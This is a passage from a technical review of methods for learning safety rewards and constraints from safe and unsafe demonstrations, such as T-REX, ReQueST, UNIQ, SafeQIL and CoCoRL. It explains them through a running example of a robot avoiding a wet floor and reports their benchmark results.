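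Scaling the weights up doesn't change which policy is optimal, but many training algorithms work poorly with very large rewards. For Atari, T-REX passes each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This is risky for a safety penalty. With the weights (−10, 2.2, 0), the sigmoid turns the rewards for wet floor, detour and goal into 0.00005, 0.90 and 0.50. The wet floor now adds slightly to the return instead of lowering it, so without discounting the mixed route narrowly beats the detour. Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation, as T-REX does in its robot simulations, avoids this problem.

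### Spreading one label over many steps

A verifier may label a whole trajectory as unsafe, but a reward has to assign a number to each state. Suppose the reward has a separate value R(s) for every state, and let n⁺(s) and n⁻(s) be the number of times the safe and unsafe trajectories visit s. Without discounting, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

∂L/∂R(s) = (n⁻(s) − n⁺(s)) / (1 + exp(Δ)).

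Gradient descent therefore lowers the reward of every state that the unsafe trajectory visits more often than the safe one, by an amount that depends only on the number of visits. Suppose the robot's short route begins with a dry corridor that the detour skips. Every failure passes through the corridor once and the wet floor once, so the learner penalises both equally, and more failures of the same kind don't change this. In a building where the corridor leads safely to the goal, the robot may avoid it.

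Short fragments can make this worse. To get more training examples from few demonstrations, T-REX compares fragments of trajectories and gives each fragment the rank of the run it came from. If a failing run has 100 steps and touches the wet floor only at step 90, about four-fifths of its 50-step fragments contain no violation, but the learner still treats each of them as the worse fragment in every comparison. Ranking fragments this way seems acceptable in games, where a better player is usually better throughout, but it works poorly when violations are rare.

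Some researchers use labels on whole runs to assess individual steps. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) treats the problem as classifying states with noisy labels, and *TraCeS* (2025) estimates how much each time step contributed to a violation. Both learn a separate safety cost. On most of its test tasks, TraCeS met the cost limit without being given either the cost function or the limit. But the noise in such labels is systematic. If every run through the corridor ends on the wet floor, no method can determine from these labels alone which of the two is dangerous.

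Pairs that differ in a single step do contain this information. The detour and the mixed route differ only in the wet floor, so their difference is (−1, 0, 0) and the gradient changes only the wet-floor weight. A simulator can produce such pairs by changing one action in a failing run and replaying the rest. *TrajEvolve* (2026) similarly removes one step from a successful run, replays the remaining actions, and labels the step as necessary if the task then fails. In one household task, the agent first took four steps to look through two irrelevant drawers, and the replay showed that those steps deserved no credit. The method is less precise when one changed action alters everything that follows.

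*SEAgent* (2025), which trains agents to use computers, has a model look for the first mistake in a failed run. It labels that action as a failure and all earlier ones as good. These labels are useful for training a policy directly, but learning a reward doesn't require locating the mistake. If the wet floor has a low reward, the agent will learn through reinforcement learning which earlier actions lead there.

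### Weighting the steps by time

*TW-CRL* (Time-Weighted Contrastive Reward Learning) assumes that later steps matter more. It defines a trap state as one from which the agent can never reach the goal, and it treats the last state of every failed run as a trap. The weight of step t in a run of length T is

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))ᵗ, where f(t) = (exp(αt) − 1) / (exp(αT) − 1).

The constant α controls how sharply the weight rises towards the end. A neural network then learns to predict +w(t) for states in successful runs and −w(t) for states in failed ones, by minimising squared error. The researchers derive w(t) as the probability that the agent is already in a trap, but they assume a constant risk at each step and then substitute one that grows, so the formula is a heuristic.

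In the failing run from the start through the corridor to the wet floor, with T = 2 and α = 2, the corridor gets a label of −0.12 and the wet floor gets −1, whereas constant labels would give both −1. The wet floor gets the largest penalty only if the recording stops at the violation. If the robot continues to the goal, the goal gets −1 and the wet floor gets a much smaller penalty. By contrast, comparing the returns of whole runs required the failing runs to continue to the goal.

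The weighting can be very steep. With the settings reported for the trap mazes (α = 2 and T = 300), the printed formula gives only the last four states a weight above one half. If a failed run ends in a harmless place, for instance because the agent ran out of time, the method penalises that place too.

TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations, then collects failures and updates the reward while the agent trains. The researchers compared it with six baselines. Four of them (GAIL, AIRL, MaxEnt and MERIT) learn only from successes, ICRL also uses imperfect demonstrations, and SASR uses failures. The table gives average returns over five runs.

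| Task | TW-CRL | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 273.1 | 208.2 (AIRL) |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253.1 | 196.3 (SASR) |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 201.3 | 113.9 (GAIL) |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94.2 | 94.0 (SASR) |
| HumanoidStand (thousands) | 144.7 | 135.4 (MERIT) |
| Ant (hundreds) | 24.3 | 18.7 (AIRL) |
| PandaReach | −5.98 | −5.97 (MaxEnt) |
| PandaPush | −34.9 | −76.1 (MERIT) |

The two trap mazes are the closest to a safety problem, and TW-CRL has a large lead in them. Maps of the learned rewards show that GAIL, AIRL and MaxEnt rewarded the demonstrated path but did not mark the traps. TW-CRL marked them, and its agent could also take a shortcut that no demonstration had used. When the goal could appear anywhere in the first trap maze, TW-CRL's return fell only from 253 to 221, while SASR's fell from 196 to 123.

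Removing either the successes or the failures slowed learning in both mazes and slightly lowered the final return. Constant labels of +1 and −1 also did worse, especially in the harder maze, so the time weights help. The comparison omits IRLF, the most obvious alternative that learns from both successes and failures. The researchers note that the method suits tasks with a clear progression and works less well for repetitive movements such as running.

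### Asking a person about hypothetical trajectories

Labels on individual transitions avoid the problem of spreading blame, but someone has to provide them, and the examples must include unsafe states. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that makes up such examples. It first learns a model of the environment, usually from random exploration. It then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

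J(τ) + λ ln p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the model, J measures how useful a label would be, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

- disagreement among several copies of the reward model
- high predicted reward, which exposes states that the model wrongly considers good
- low predicted reward, which adds more unsafe states to the data
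- distance from the trajectories that already have labels.

The second version searches for counterexamples to the learned reward. A person labels each transition as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the label. The reward is the average of three fixed values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. An agent then plans with the learned reward and the environment model.

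In the main safety test, an agent on a square map had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started in the lower left corner, near the goal, during training, but in the upper right, near the trap, during the test. Unsafe states had a reward of −10, neutral states 0 and good states 1. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines, one that followed the current reward and one that acted at random. Both baselines could query only states visited in the training environment.

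ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, while the baselines recognised none and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. But the set-up strongly favoured ReQueST. It could request labels for any point on the map, whereas the baselines rarely got near the trap during training, and the researchers had written the environment model for this task by hand. A simpler method that requested labels for random points also learned the task, but needed more labels. When testing started from the same point as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

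The Car Racing results are probably more informative, because training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST again beat both baselines, which seldom drove off the road and so had few unsafe examples to learn from. Removing the search for low-reward trajectories hurt performance more than removing any of the other three searches. In all the experiments, however, a program with access to the true reward simulated the person.

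Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the approach with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve of how good each moment was.

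Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of the falls with ReQueST were mistakes by the contractors. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, but it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average.

The original three labels worked poorly in this task. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no good examples, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves gave the reward model information about every moment, including how close the agent was to an apple or to danger. As Rahtz and colleagues point out, the curves' usefulness depends on danger being visible in advance. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor gives little warning before dropping the cup.

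### Moving away from undesirable demonstrations

Hoang and colleagues designed UNIQ to move a policy as far as possible from undesirable demonstrations. It works offline, from two fixed sets of recorded runs, one labelled undesirable and a larger unlabelled one that mixes good and bad behaviour.

UNIQ first estimates the ratio

ρ(s, a) = (frequency of the pair in the undesirable data) / (frequency in the unlabelled data).

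It then learns a value function Q and computes the reward from the soft Bellman equation as r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The training objective lowers this reward where the ratio is high while keeping the value of the starting states high. Finally, the policy imitates the actions in the unlabelled data, giving more weight to those with higher Q. Imitation keeps the policy from choosing actions that don't appear in the data.

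UNIQ's ratio partly solves the problem of harmless steps. Suppose the unlabelled set has 400 safe and 1,600 undesirable runs of equal length. A step that occurs equally often in all runs has a ratio of 1, one that occurs only in undesirable runs has 1.25, and one that occurs only in safe runs has 0. The steps found only in undesirable runs therefore stand out only slightly from the shared ones. Their ratio would be 2 if the set had 1,600 safe runs, and 1.06 if it had 100.

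Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ in Safety-Gym, where simulated robots drive to goals or press buttons and incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. A run counted as undesirable if its total cost exceeded a limit. SafeDICE and DWBC are earlier methods that can also use bad demonstrations. These results are for the mix of 400 safe and 1,600 undesirable runs, with the return first and the cost second:

| Task | Plain imitation | DWBC | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
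|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 27.1 / 48.8 | 26.9 / 45.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car-Goal | 34.1 / 52.0 | 32.8 / 47.4 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point-Button | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.3 / 113.2 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car-Button | 21.0 / 191.4 | 18.7 / 178.0 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost in every task. In the two Goal tasks, its cost was about 40 percent lower than SafeDICE's and its return was less than a fifth lower, which is a good trade. Its result in Car-Button is less impressive. If a robot that stands still has no return and no cost, running SafeDICE a quarter of the time and standing still otherwise would give a return of about 5.4 and a cost of about 50, both better than UNIQ's.

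Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an undesirable run may contain good actions and leave the problem of extracting them to future work. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) appears to present the published version of the method. The same group also developed ContraDICE, the method that subtracts one KL divergence from another, for cases where some good demonstrations are available. Given one expert run, ten bad runs and a large unlabelled set for each of 18 datasets, ContraDICE had an average score of 94.1, compared with 78.8 without the bad runs and 19.5 for SafeDICE. However, the bad runs came from less skilled behaviour, so these scores measure competence at the task rather than safety.

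### Which of these methods are inverse reinforcement learning?

In the strict sense, IRL infers a reward by inverting a model of how an agent behaves under that reward, such as one in which the agent acts optimally or follows a maximum-entropy policy. UNIQ is only partly IRL in this sense, because it uses the maximum-entropy equations to convert between rewards and values but doesn't assume that the undesirable demonstrators were pursuing the reward it learns.

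T-REX, TW-CRL and ReQueST learn rewards by supervised learning, although the first two are presented as IRL. T-REX models how someone compares two trajectories and assumes nothing about why the agents that produced them acted as they did. When the labels come from a verifier, which applies a rule rather than choosing at random, the comparison model is only a convenient loss. TW-CRL learns to predict a number for each state, and ReQueST learns to predict a label for each transition.

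*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) also uses supervised learning. Wu and Cao train a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from recorded failures, and reward the agent for behaving differently from them. In five of six simulated control tasks, their method beat two methods that use expert demonstrations. But the failures came from a random policy, so the agent mainly learned not to move at random. The agent still received the environment's own reward when one was available.

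Supervised methods are simpler and usually need less computation, but they ignore what an expert could have done but didn't. The robot's expert could have stayed at the start but chose to go to the goal. Strict IRL can infer from this that the goal is worth reaching. The ranking loss uses only the recorded runs, so it gives the goal a weight of zero, as the maximum-margin weights did, unless the comparisons rank a run in which the robot stays put below the detour.

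## Safety rules that a reward cannot express

CEGAL, IRLF and the ranking methods all look for a reward that scores safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. For some safety rules no such reward exists, and finding more counterexamples doesn't help. Whether one exists depends on whether the rule forbids a state outright, limits how often something may happen, or forbids a combination of events.

A ban on a state, such as the wet floor, is easy to express with a negative weight. The optimal policy then avoids the wet floor if a dry route exists and the penalty outweighs the robot's gain from the short route. But if the robot can slip onto the wet floor from every route, no policy satisfies the ban, and the engineer has to decide how much risk to accept.

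### Limits on how often

The usual model for a rule that tolerates some risk is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). It adds a cost function c and a limit b to an ordinary MDP, and the agent solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b.

If the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters the wet floor, and there is no discounting, its expected cost is the probability of entering. A limit of b = 0.05 then allows it to enter in 5 runs out of 100.

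Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a very small example of a limit that no reward can replace. There is one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂, with rewards 0 and 1, and the agent may choose a₂ at most three quarters of the time. The best policy uses this allowance in full. Now drop the limit and look for rewards r₁ and r₂ that make the same mixture the only optimal policy. An agent that chooses a₂ with probability p has an expected reward of

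r₁ + p(r₂ − r₁),

which is a straight line in p. If r₂ is larger, the best choice is p = 1, and if r₁ is larger, it is p = 0. If they are equal, every p is optimal, including p = 1, which breaks the rule. No choice of rewards puts a single peak at p = 0.75.

An engineer might not mind this, because setting r₁ above r₂ produces an agent that always chooses a₁, which is safe but leaves the allowance unused. CEGAL also trains only policies that are optimal for an unconstrained reward, which may partly explain why its cart-pole policies often stayed well below their risk limits.

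Sometimes, however, no reward can guarantee safety. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers two actions that the agent may each choose at most half the time. For example, a robot might have to use one of two corridors on each run, where the residents of each corridor tolerate it on at most half of its runs. The robot obeys both limits only if it uses each corridor half the time. A reward that makes this mixture optimal must be equal for both corridors, but then always using the same corridor is also optimal. Since every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises, every reward here has an unsafe optimal policy.

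Entropy regularisation, the bonus for randomness in maximum-entropy methods, removes part of the problem because it turns the straight line into a curve. The agent then chooses a₂ three quarters of the time if r₂ − r₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with a strictly convex regulariser, and under a mild condition on the limits, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with reward R − ξc, for some weight ξ ≥ 0.

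The right penalty depends on the task, though. In a second example the rewards are 0 and 2, and a maximum-entropy agent without a limit would choose a₂ 88 percent of the time. A penalty of about 0.9 on a₂ reduces this to 75 percent. If the reward for a₂ later rises to 3, the agent chooses it 89 percent of the time under the same penalty, while a constraint would still keep it at 75 percent.

### Rules about combinations of events

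Suppose the robot passes two switches, each of which starts one motor of a lifting platform. The platform tips over if exactly one motor runs and stays level otherwise. The state records only the robot's position. Pressing the first switch therefore adds a fixed amount x to the return and pressing the second adds y, whatever the robot did before.

| Switches pressed | Safe? | Added return |
|---|---|---|
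| Neither | Yes | 0 |
| Both | Yes | x + y |
| First only | No | x |
| Second only | No | y |

The two safe returns add up to x + y, and so do the two unsafe ones. If each safe run scored higher than each unsafe run, the safe total would be larger. So no values of x and y can separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones.

On such data, the four safe–unsafe pairs have return differences of −x, −y, x and y, so the ranking loss is lowest at x = y = 0, where each pair contributes ln 2. A loss that stays near ln 2 per pair may therefore mean that the state is missing something the rule depends on, although poor features or wrong labels could have the same effect.

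A reward can still produce safe behaviour here by favouring one of the safe cases. With x = y = 1, the robot presses both switches. But if the second switch jams, the robot still presses the first and the platform tips over, because a return of 1 is better than 0.

Adding one bit to the state to record whether the first motor is running fixes this. At the second switch, the reward can now be −1 for leaving the motors in different states and 0 otherwise, so both safe runs return 0 and both unsafe runs return −1. If the robot's model includes the jammed second switch, the robot will leave the first one alone.

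Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this limitation in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. They consider three ways to describe a task (a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories) and prove that each can express tasks that no Markov reward captures.

Whether a reward can express a rule also depends on how the designer wants to rank the permitted cases. If the rule forbade only pressing both switches together, x = y = −1 would score the forbidden case below the other three. But scoring those three equally would require x = y = 0, and the forbidden case would then tie with them. Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure that has two states and four policies.

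Polynomial-time algorithms can construct a suitable reward for a given task and environment or report that none exists. For a small environment with a known model, an engineer can run this check before learning anything. If no suitable reward exists, adding memory to the state is practical when the rule depends on one or two events, but ten yes-or-no events can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

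*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three further classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start.

### Learning a cost instead of a reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) keeps the task reward as it is and infers a separate constraint from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model of the expert. If C is a set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a demonstration that avoids C is

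P(τ | C) = exp G(τ) / Z(C), where Z(C) = Σ exp G(τ′) over all trajectories τ′ that avoid C.

The task reward is known, so the numerator is fixed. The learner can raise the probability only by shrinking Z(C), which it does by forbidding high-return trajectories that the expert never took.

Suppose the task reward gives the short route a return of 2, the detour 1, the mixed route 0 and a trip through a dry side room −1. Without constraints, the expert should take the detour only 24 percent of the time. If every demonstration takes it, something must be keeping the expert off the short route. Forbidding the wet floor raises the detour's probability to 88 percent, while forbidding only the side room leaves it at 24 percent. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, choosing the one that raises this probability most, so it forbids the wet floor first. Whether it then forbids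 the side room, which would raise the probability to 100 percent, depends on its stopping rule.

This inference needs the task reward, because without it the learner could explain the same demonstrations by assuming that the expert likes the detour. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour, so most methods assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Without a preference for small sets, the learner could forbid everything the expert did not do.

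In large environments, a neural network usually replaces the explicit set. It estimates the probability φ(s, a) that action a is allowed in state s, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns this estimate into a hard constraint with cost 1 − φ and limit 0. Training alternates between finding a policy that maximises the task reward under the current constraint and updating the constraint to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) formulates this as a two-level optimisation.

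The learner's own trajectories thus replace counterexamples, but no verifier checks them. The method treats a rewarding trajectory as forbidden because the expert did not take it. The learner will therefore forbid a safe shortcut if the expert didn't know about it.

The learner may also break the real rule while it explores. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this by learning a model of the dynamics from the expert's transitions. They use the model to generate trajectories that stay near the demonstrations but would earn more reward, and treat these as unsafe examples without running them. In simulated robotic control tasks, this led to safer behaviour than existing offline methods did, even though all the recorded data were safe.

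### SafeQIL

Some ICRL methods multiply φ over a whole run, which makes them very strict. A run of 200 steps with φ = 0.99 at each step scores only 0.13. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, therefore assess states individually. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations, and combines it with the task reward:

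φ(s) · R(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · ln φ(s)

In SafeQIL, the agent earns the task reward in familiar states and receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The method also discourages the estimated value of an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of a similar demonstrated state, so that the agent doesn't favor an untested shortcut over what the expert did. SafeQIL has access to the task reward but not the cost, and in effect it learns a penalty rather than an explicit constraint.

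Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated driving and pushing tasks. They trained every method with three random seeds, then ran 40 test episodes. SAC is a standard algorithm that ignores safety, SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations, and VICRL learns a probability distribution over constraints. The table lists the average reward, then the average cost.

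| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

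SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 92 percent lower than SAC's, and lower than that of the original ICRL algorithm in every task. But it gave up a lot of reward. If a robot that stands still has no reward and no cost, running SAC in 70 percent of PointGoal episodes and standing still in the rest would match SafeQIL's cost and earn a reward of about 19, compared with SafeQIL's 5.3. The same approach beats SafeQIL in both car tasks. SafeQIL clearly wins only in PointCircle, where its reward is 27 and this approach would earn about 4.

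The human drivers had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, so a policy can be both safe and effective. I suspect much of the difficulty arises because SafeQIL penalises unfamiliar states whether or not they are dangerous, and forty demonstrations leave many safe states unvisited.

### Constraints when the task reward is unknown

Lindner and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is known. Their method, CoCoRL, uses demonstrations from experts who pursue different, unknown goals under the same constraints, such as drivers who turn left or right but obey the same traffic rules. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

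If two policies each keep their expected cost below a limit, so does any mixture of them, because the mixture's cost is the weighted average of theirs. CoCoRL therefore forms the convex hull of the demonstrated policies' feature expectations and allows only policies whose feature expectations lie inside it. Suppose one expert enters the wet floor in 4 percent of runs and another never does. Every allowed policy then enters it in at most 4 percent of runs. CoCoRL doesn't need the true limit or the experts' rewards to guarantee this.

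This guarantee requires the experts to be safe but not necessarily optimal. CoCoRL is cautious, however, and also rules out any safe policy outside the hull. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. When the learner has to estimate the feature expectations from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds only up to a small error.

In tests on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe across 100 random seeds. They were also safe when the goals changed or the agent's moves became deterministic. None of the three IRL baselines learned safe policies, not even the one that knew the experts' task rewards. An idealised imitator was safe under the original dynamics but not when they changed.

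The second test used a simulated road junction and five seeds. In one version, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task was to drive straight on. CoCoRL stayed safe and reached high returns with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, its optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car waited at the junction instead. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. These violations were worse when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues think the learned penalty was probably the wrong size for the new task.

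### What an active constraint hides

A learner that knows the constraint may still be unable to determine the expert's reward. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example with rewards of 0 and 2, the expert chooses a₂ 75 percent of the time because the limit allows no more. A constraint that holds with equality is called active. A learner that ignores the limit infers a reward difference of 1.1 instead of 2, while one that knows the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because an expert with a difference of 2, 5 or 100 would choose a₂ equally often.

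Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this holds generally. If R is consistent with the expert's behaviour and c is the cost of an active constraint, then R + ξc is also consistent for every ξ ≥ 0. For an unconstrained maximum-entropy expert in a known environment, the feasible rewards differ only by potential shaping. Active constraints enlarge this set.

The added term has a positive sign, so if an expert uses up a 5 percent allowance for the wet floor, the demonstrations are compatible with a reward that strongly favours wet floors. This reward is harmless while the constraint is in place, but if an engineer reuses it without the constraint, the robot may seek out water.

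Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how large the error can be in a 36-cell grid world, where the agent could spend at most 2 percent of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. They learned rewards with and without knowledge of these limits, using features for either the 20 boundary cells or all 36. They then measured how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible value under the expert's reward.

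| Method | Shortfall under the original limits | Shortfall with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, 20 features | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knows the limits, 36 features | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 features | 0.01 | 0.59 |

With 36 features, the learner that ignored the constraints appeared nearly correct under the original conditions but had the largest error when those conditions changed. It had learned a reward that included the effect of the constraints.

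### A penalty or a constraint?

The main argument for a constraint is that it still holds when the task changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fits the robot well. The short route earns 10 and the detour 9, but the expert takes the detour. A penalty of 1.5 for crossing the wet floor explains this choice, because it lowers the short route's reward to 8.5. If the detour earns only 8 in another building, a robot with that penalty crosses the wet floor, while a robot with a constraint still takes the detour. The junction experiment also supports this argument.

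Penalties have practical advantages, however. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by Hugessen and colleagues to learn the combined reward R − λc with ordinary IRL and then train on it directly. This avoids constrained optimisation and makes learning more stable. A penalty also rewards the robot for reducing its risk below the limit, whereas under a constraint with a limit of 5 percent, a risk of 4.9 percent is as acceptable as zero. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the constrained problem has no solution, but a penalty still identifies the least bad option.

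When a verifier supplies the counterexamples, the engineer has already written down the safety rule, so there is little reason to infer from demonstrations that the wet floor is forbidden. The engineer can impose the rule as a constraint and use the demonstrations only to learn the task reward, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. I think this design is better whenever it is possible.

A separate constraint requires a rule that the engineer can write as a cost on individual steps, with extra memory if necessary, and a training algorithm that can handle constraints. A verifier that only passes or fails whole runs doesn't provide such a cost, so the learner has to work out from the counterexamples which steps to penalise, whether the penalty goes into the reward or into a separate constraint.

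## Which rewards fit the same safe and unsafe trajectories

Usually, many rewards separate the same safe trajectories from the same unsafe ones, so counterexamples rarely determine which steps to penalise or by how much. A learning algorithm returns one of these rewards. Some differences between them never affect the robot's behaviour, but others determine whether it walks through water in a new building.

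### The cone of separating rewards

With a linear reward, a safe trajectory scores higher than an unsafe one if w · d > 0, where w is the reward's weight vector and d is the safe trajectory's feature totals minus the unsafe one's. The weight vectors that satisfy this condition fill a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. Ten safe and five unsafe trajectories give 50 pairs and so 50 half-spaces, and the weights of a separating reward must lie in all of them. The overlap is a convex cone, so if two weight vectors separate the data, their sum and any positive multiple of either do too.

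The mixed route requires w₁ < 0, which leaves 180 of the 360 degrees of possible directions on a plot of the robot's w₁ against w₂. The short route requires w₂ > w₁, which reduces the range to 135 degrees. Every direction in that range fits all the labels. If no reward can express the rule, as with the lifting platform and its two switches, the half-spaces have no point in common, so the cone is empty.

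### What varies inside the cone

The scale of the weights is free, although it does matter if training adds a bonus for randomness.

The data don't constrain the goal's weight either, because all three routes reach the goal. The weights (−1, 0, 100) and (−1, 0, −100) both separate the safe and unsafe routes. With the second set, a robot that is allowed to stay at the start never leaves.

Pairs of safe and unsafe trajectories also don't restrict the reward of a place that no trajectory visited, such as a staircase. A neural network will still assign the staircase a reward, but that reward depends on the network's design and initial weights rather than on evidence.

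When two features always occur together, the data don't determine how to divide a penalty between them. If a yellow sign stands beside every wet floor in the data, the mixed route requires only that the weights on water and sign add up to less than zero. A learner could put −1 on the water and 0 on the sign, 0 on the water and −1 on the sign, or −3 on the water and +2 on the sign. A robot that penalises only the sign will walk onto a wet floor that has no sign.

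The most important of these freedoms is often how much weight the reward gives safety relative to the task. The weights (−0.01, 0, 1) and (−5, 0, 1) are both in the cone. If someone closes the detour, the robot crosses the wet floor under (−0.01, 0, 1), because the goal is worth far more than the penalty, but stays at the start under (−5, 0, 1). The trajectories can't distinguish these weights because none of them involved that choice.

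Adding a safe trajectory in which the robot stays at the start would help here. That trajectory would have to score higher than the short route, which requires w₁ + w₃ < 0, meaning that the penalty must outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. This condition would also have ruled out CEGAL's final weights for the robot, (−1, 2, 2)/3.

### Moving a penalty without changing a return

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, and only the two ends remain. For a trajectory of n steps,

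G′(τ) = G(τ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If every run starts in the same state and ends in a state with zero potential, shaping changes all returns by the same amount, so the ranking of full runs and the optimal policy stay the same.

Suppose the true reward charges the robot 1 for entering the wet floor. Take γ = 1, and let Φ be 1 on the wet floor and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 1 to every move onto the wet floor and subtracts 1 from every move off it. Leaving aside the reward for the goal, the two versions are:

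| | Penalty for entering | Penalty for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Move onto the wet floor | −1 | 0 |
| Move from the wet floor to the goal | 0 | −1 |
| Return of the short route | −1 | −1 |
| Return of the mixed route | −1 | −1 |
| Return of the detour | 0 | 0 |

No set of labels on full runs can distinguish these rewards. Their totals differ if a time limit ends the run while the robot is still in the water, because the robot then never receives the penalty for leaving.

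Comparing shorter pieces of the trajectories can distinguish these rewards. The first step of the short route enters the water, while the first step of the detour does not. Requiring the detour's first step to score strictly higher rules out the penalty for leaving, which gives both steps a reward of 0. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of state features also rules it out, because the robot is then penalized for being on the wet floor rather than for a particular move. Using a network that takes whole transitions as input does not rule it out.

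### What unlimited data would determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much of the reward would remain open even with unlimited data of various kinds. They say that data determine a reward "up to" a set of changes if two rewards produce the same data exactly when one of those changes turns one reward into the other. Besides shaping and scaling, they use three kinds of change:

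- An optimality-preserving transformation replaces R₁ with any R₂ for which some function Ψ satisfies E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. In other words, the states may take any new values and the inferior actions may fall short by any amount, as long as the same actions remain optimal.
- Redistribution over next states changes R(s, a, s′) in any way that keeps its expected value the same for each state and action. If an action has two possible outcomes, one can become better as long as the other becomes worse.
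- A mask lets the reward vary freely on certain transitions. Impossible transitions have zero probability under the dynamics, and unreachable ones cannot occur in any run from a starting state.

| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The set of all optimal policies | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| A maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
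| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | A mask of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the changes listed for noisy comparisons of full trajectories, and positive scaling |
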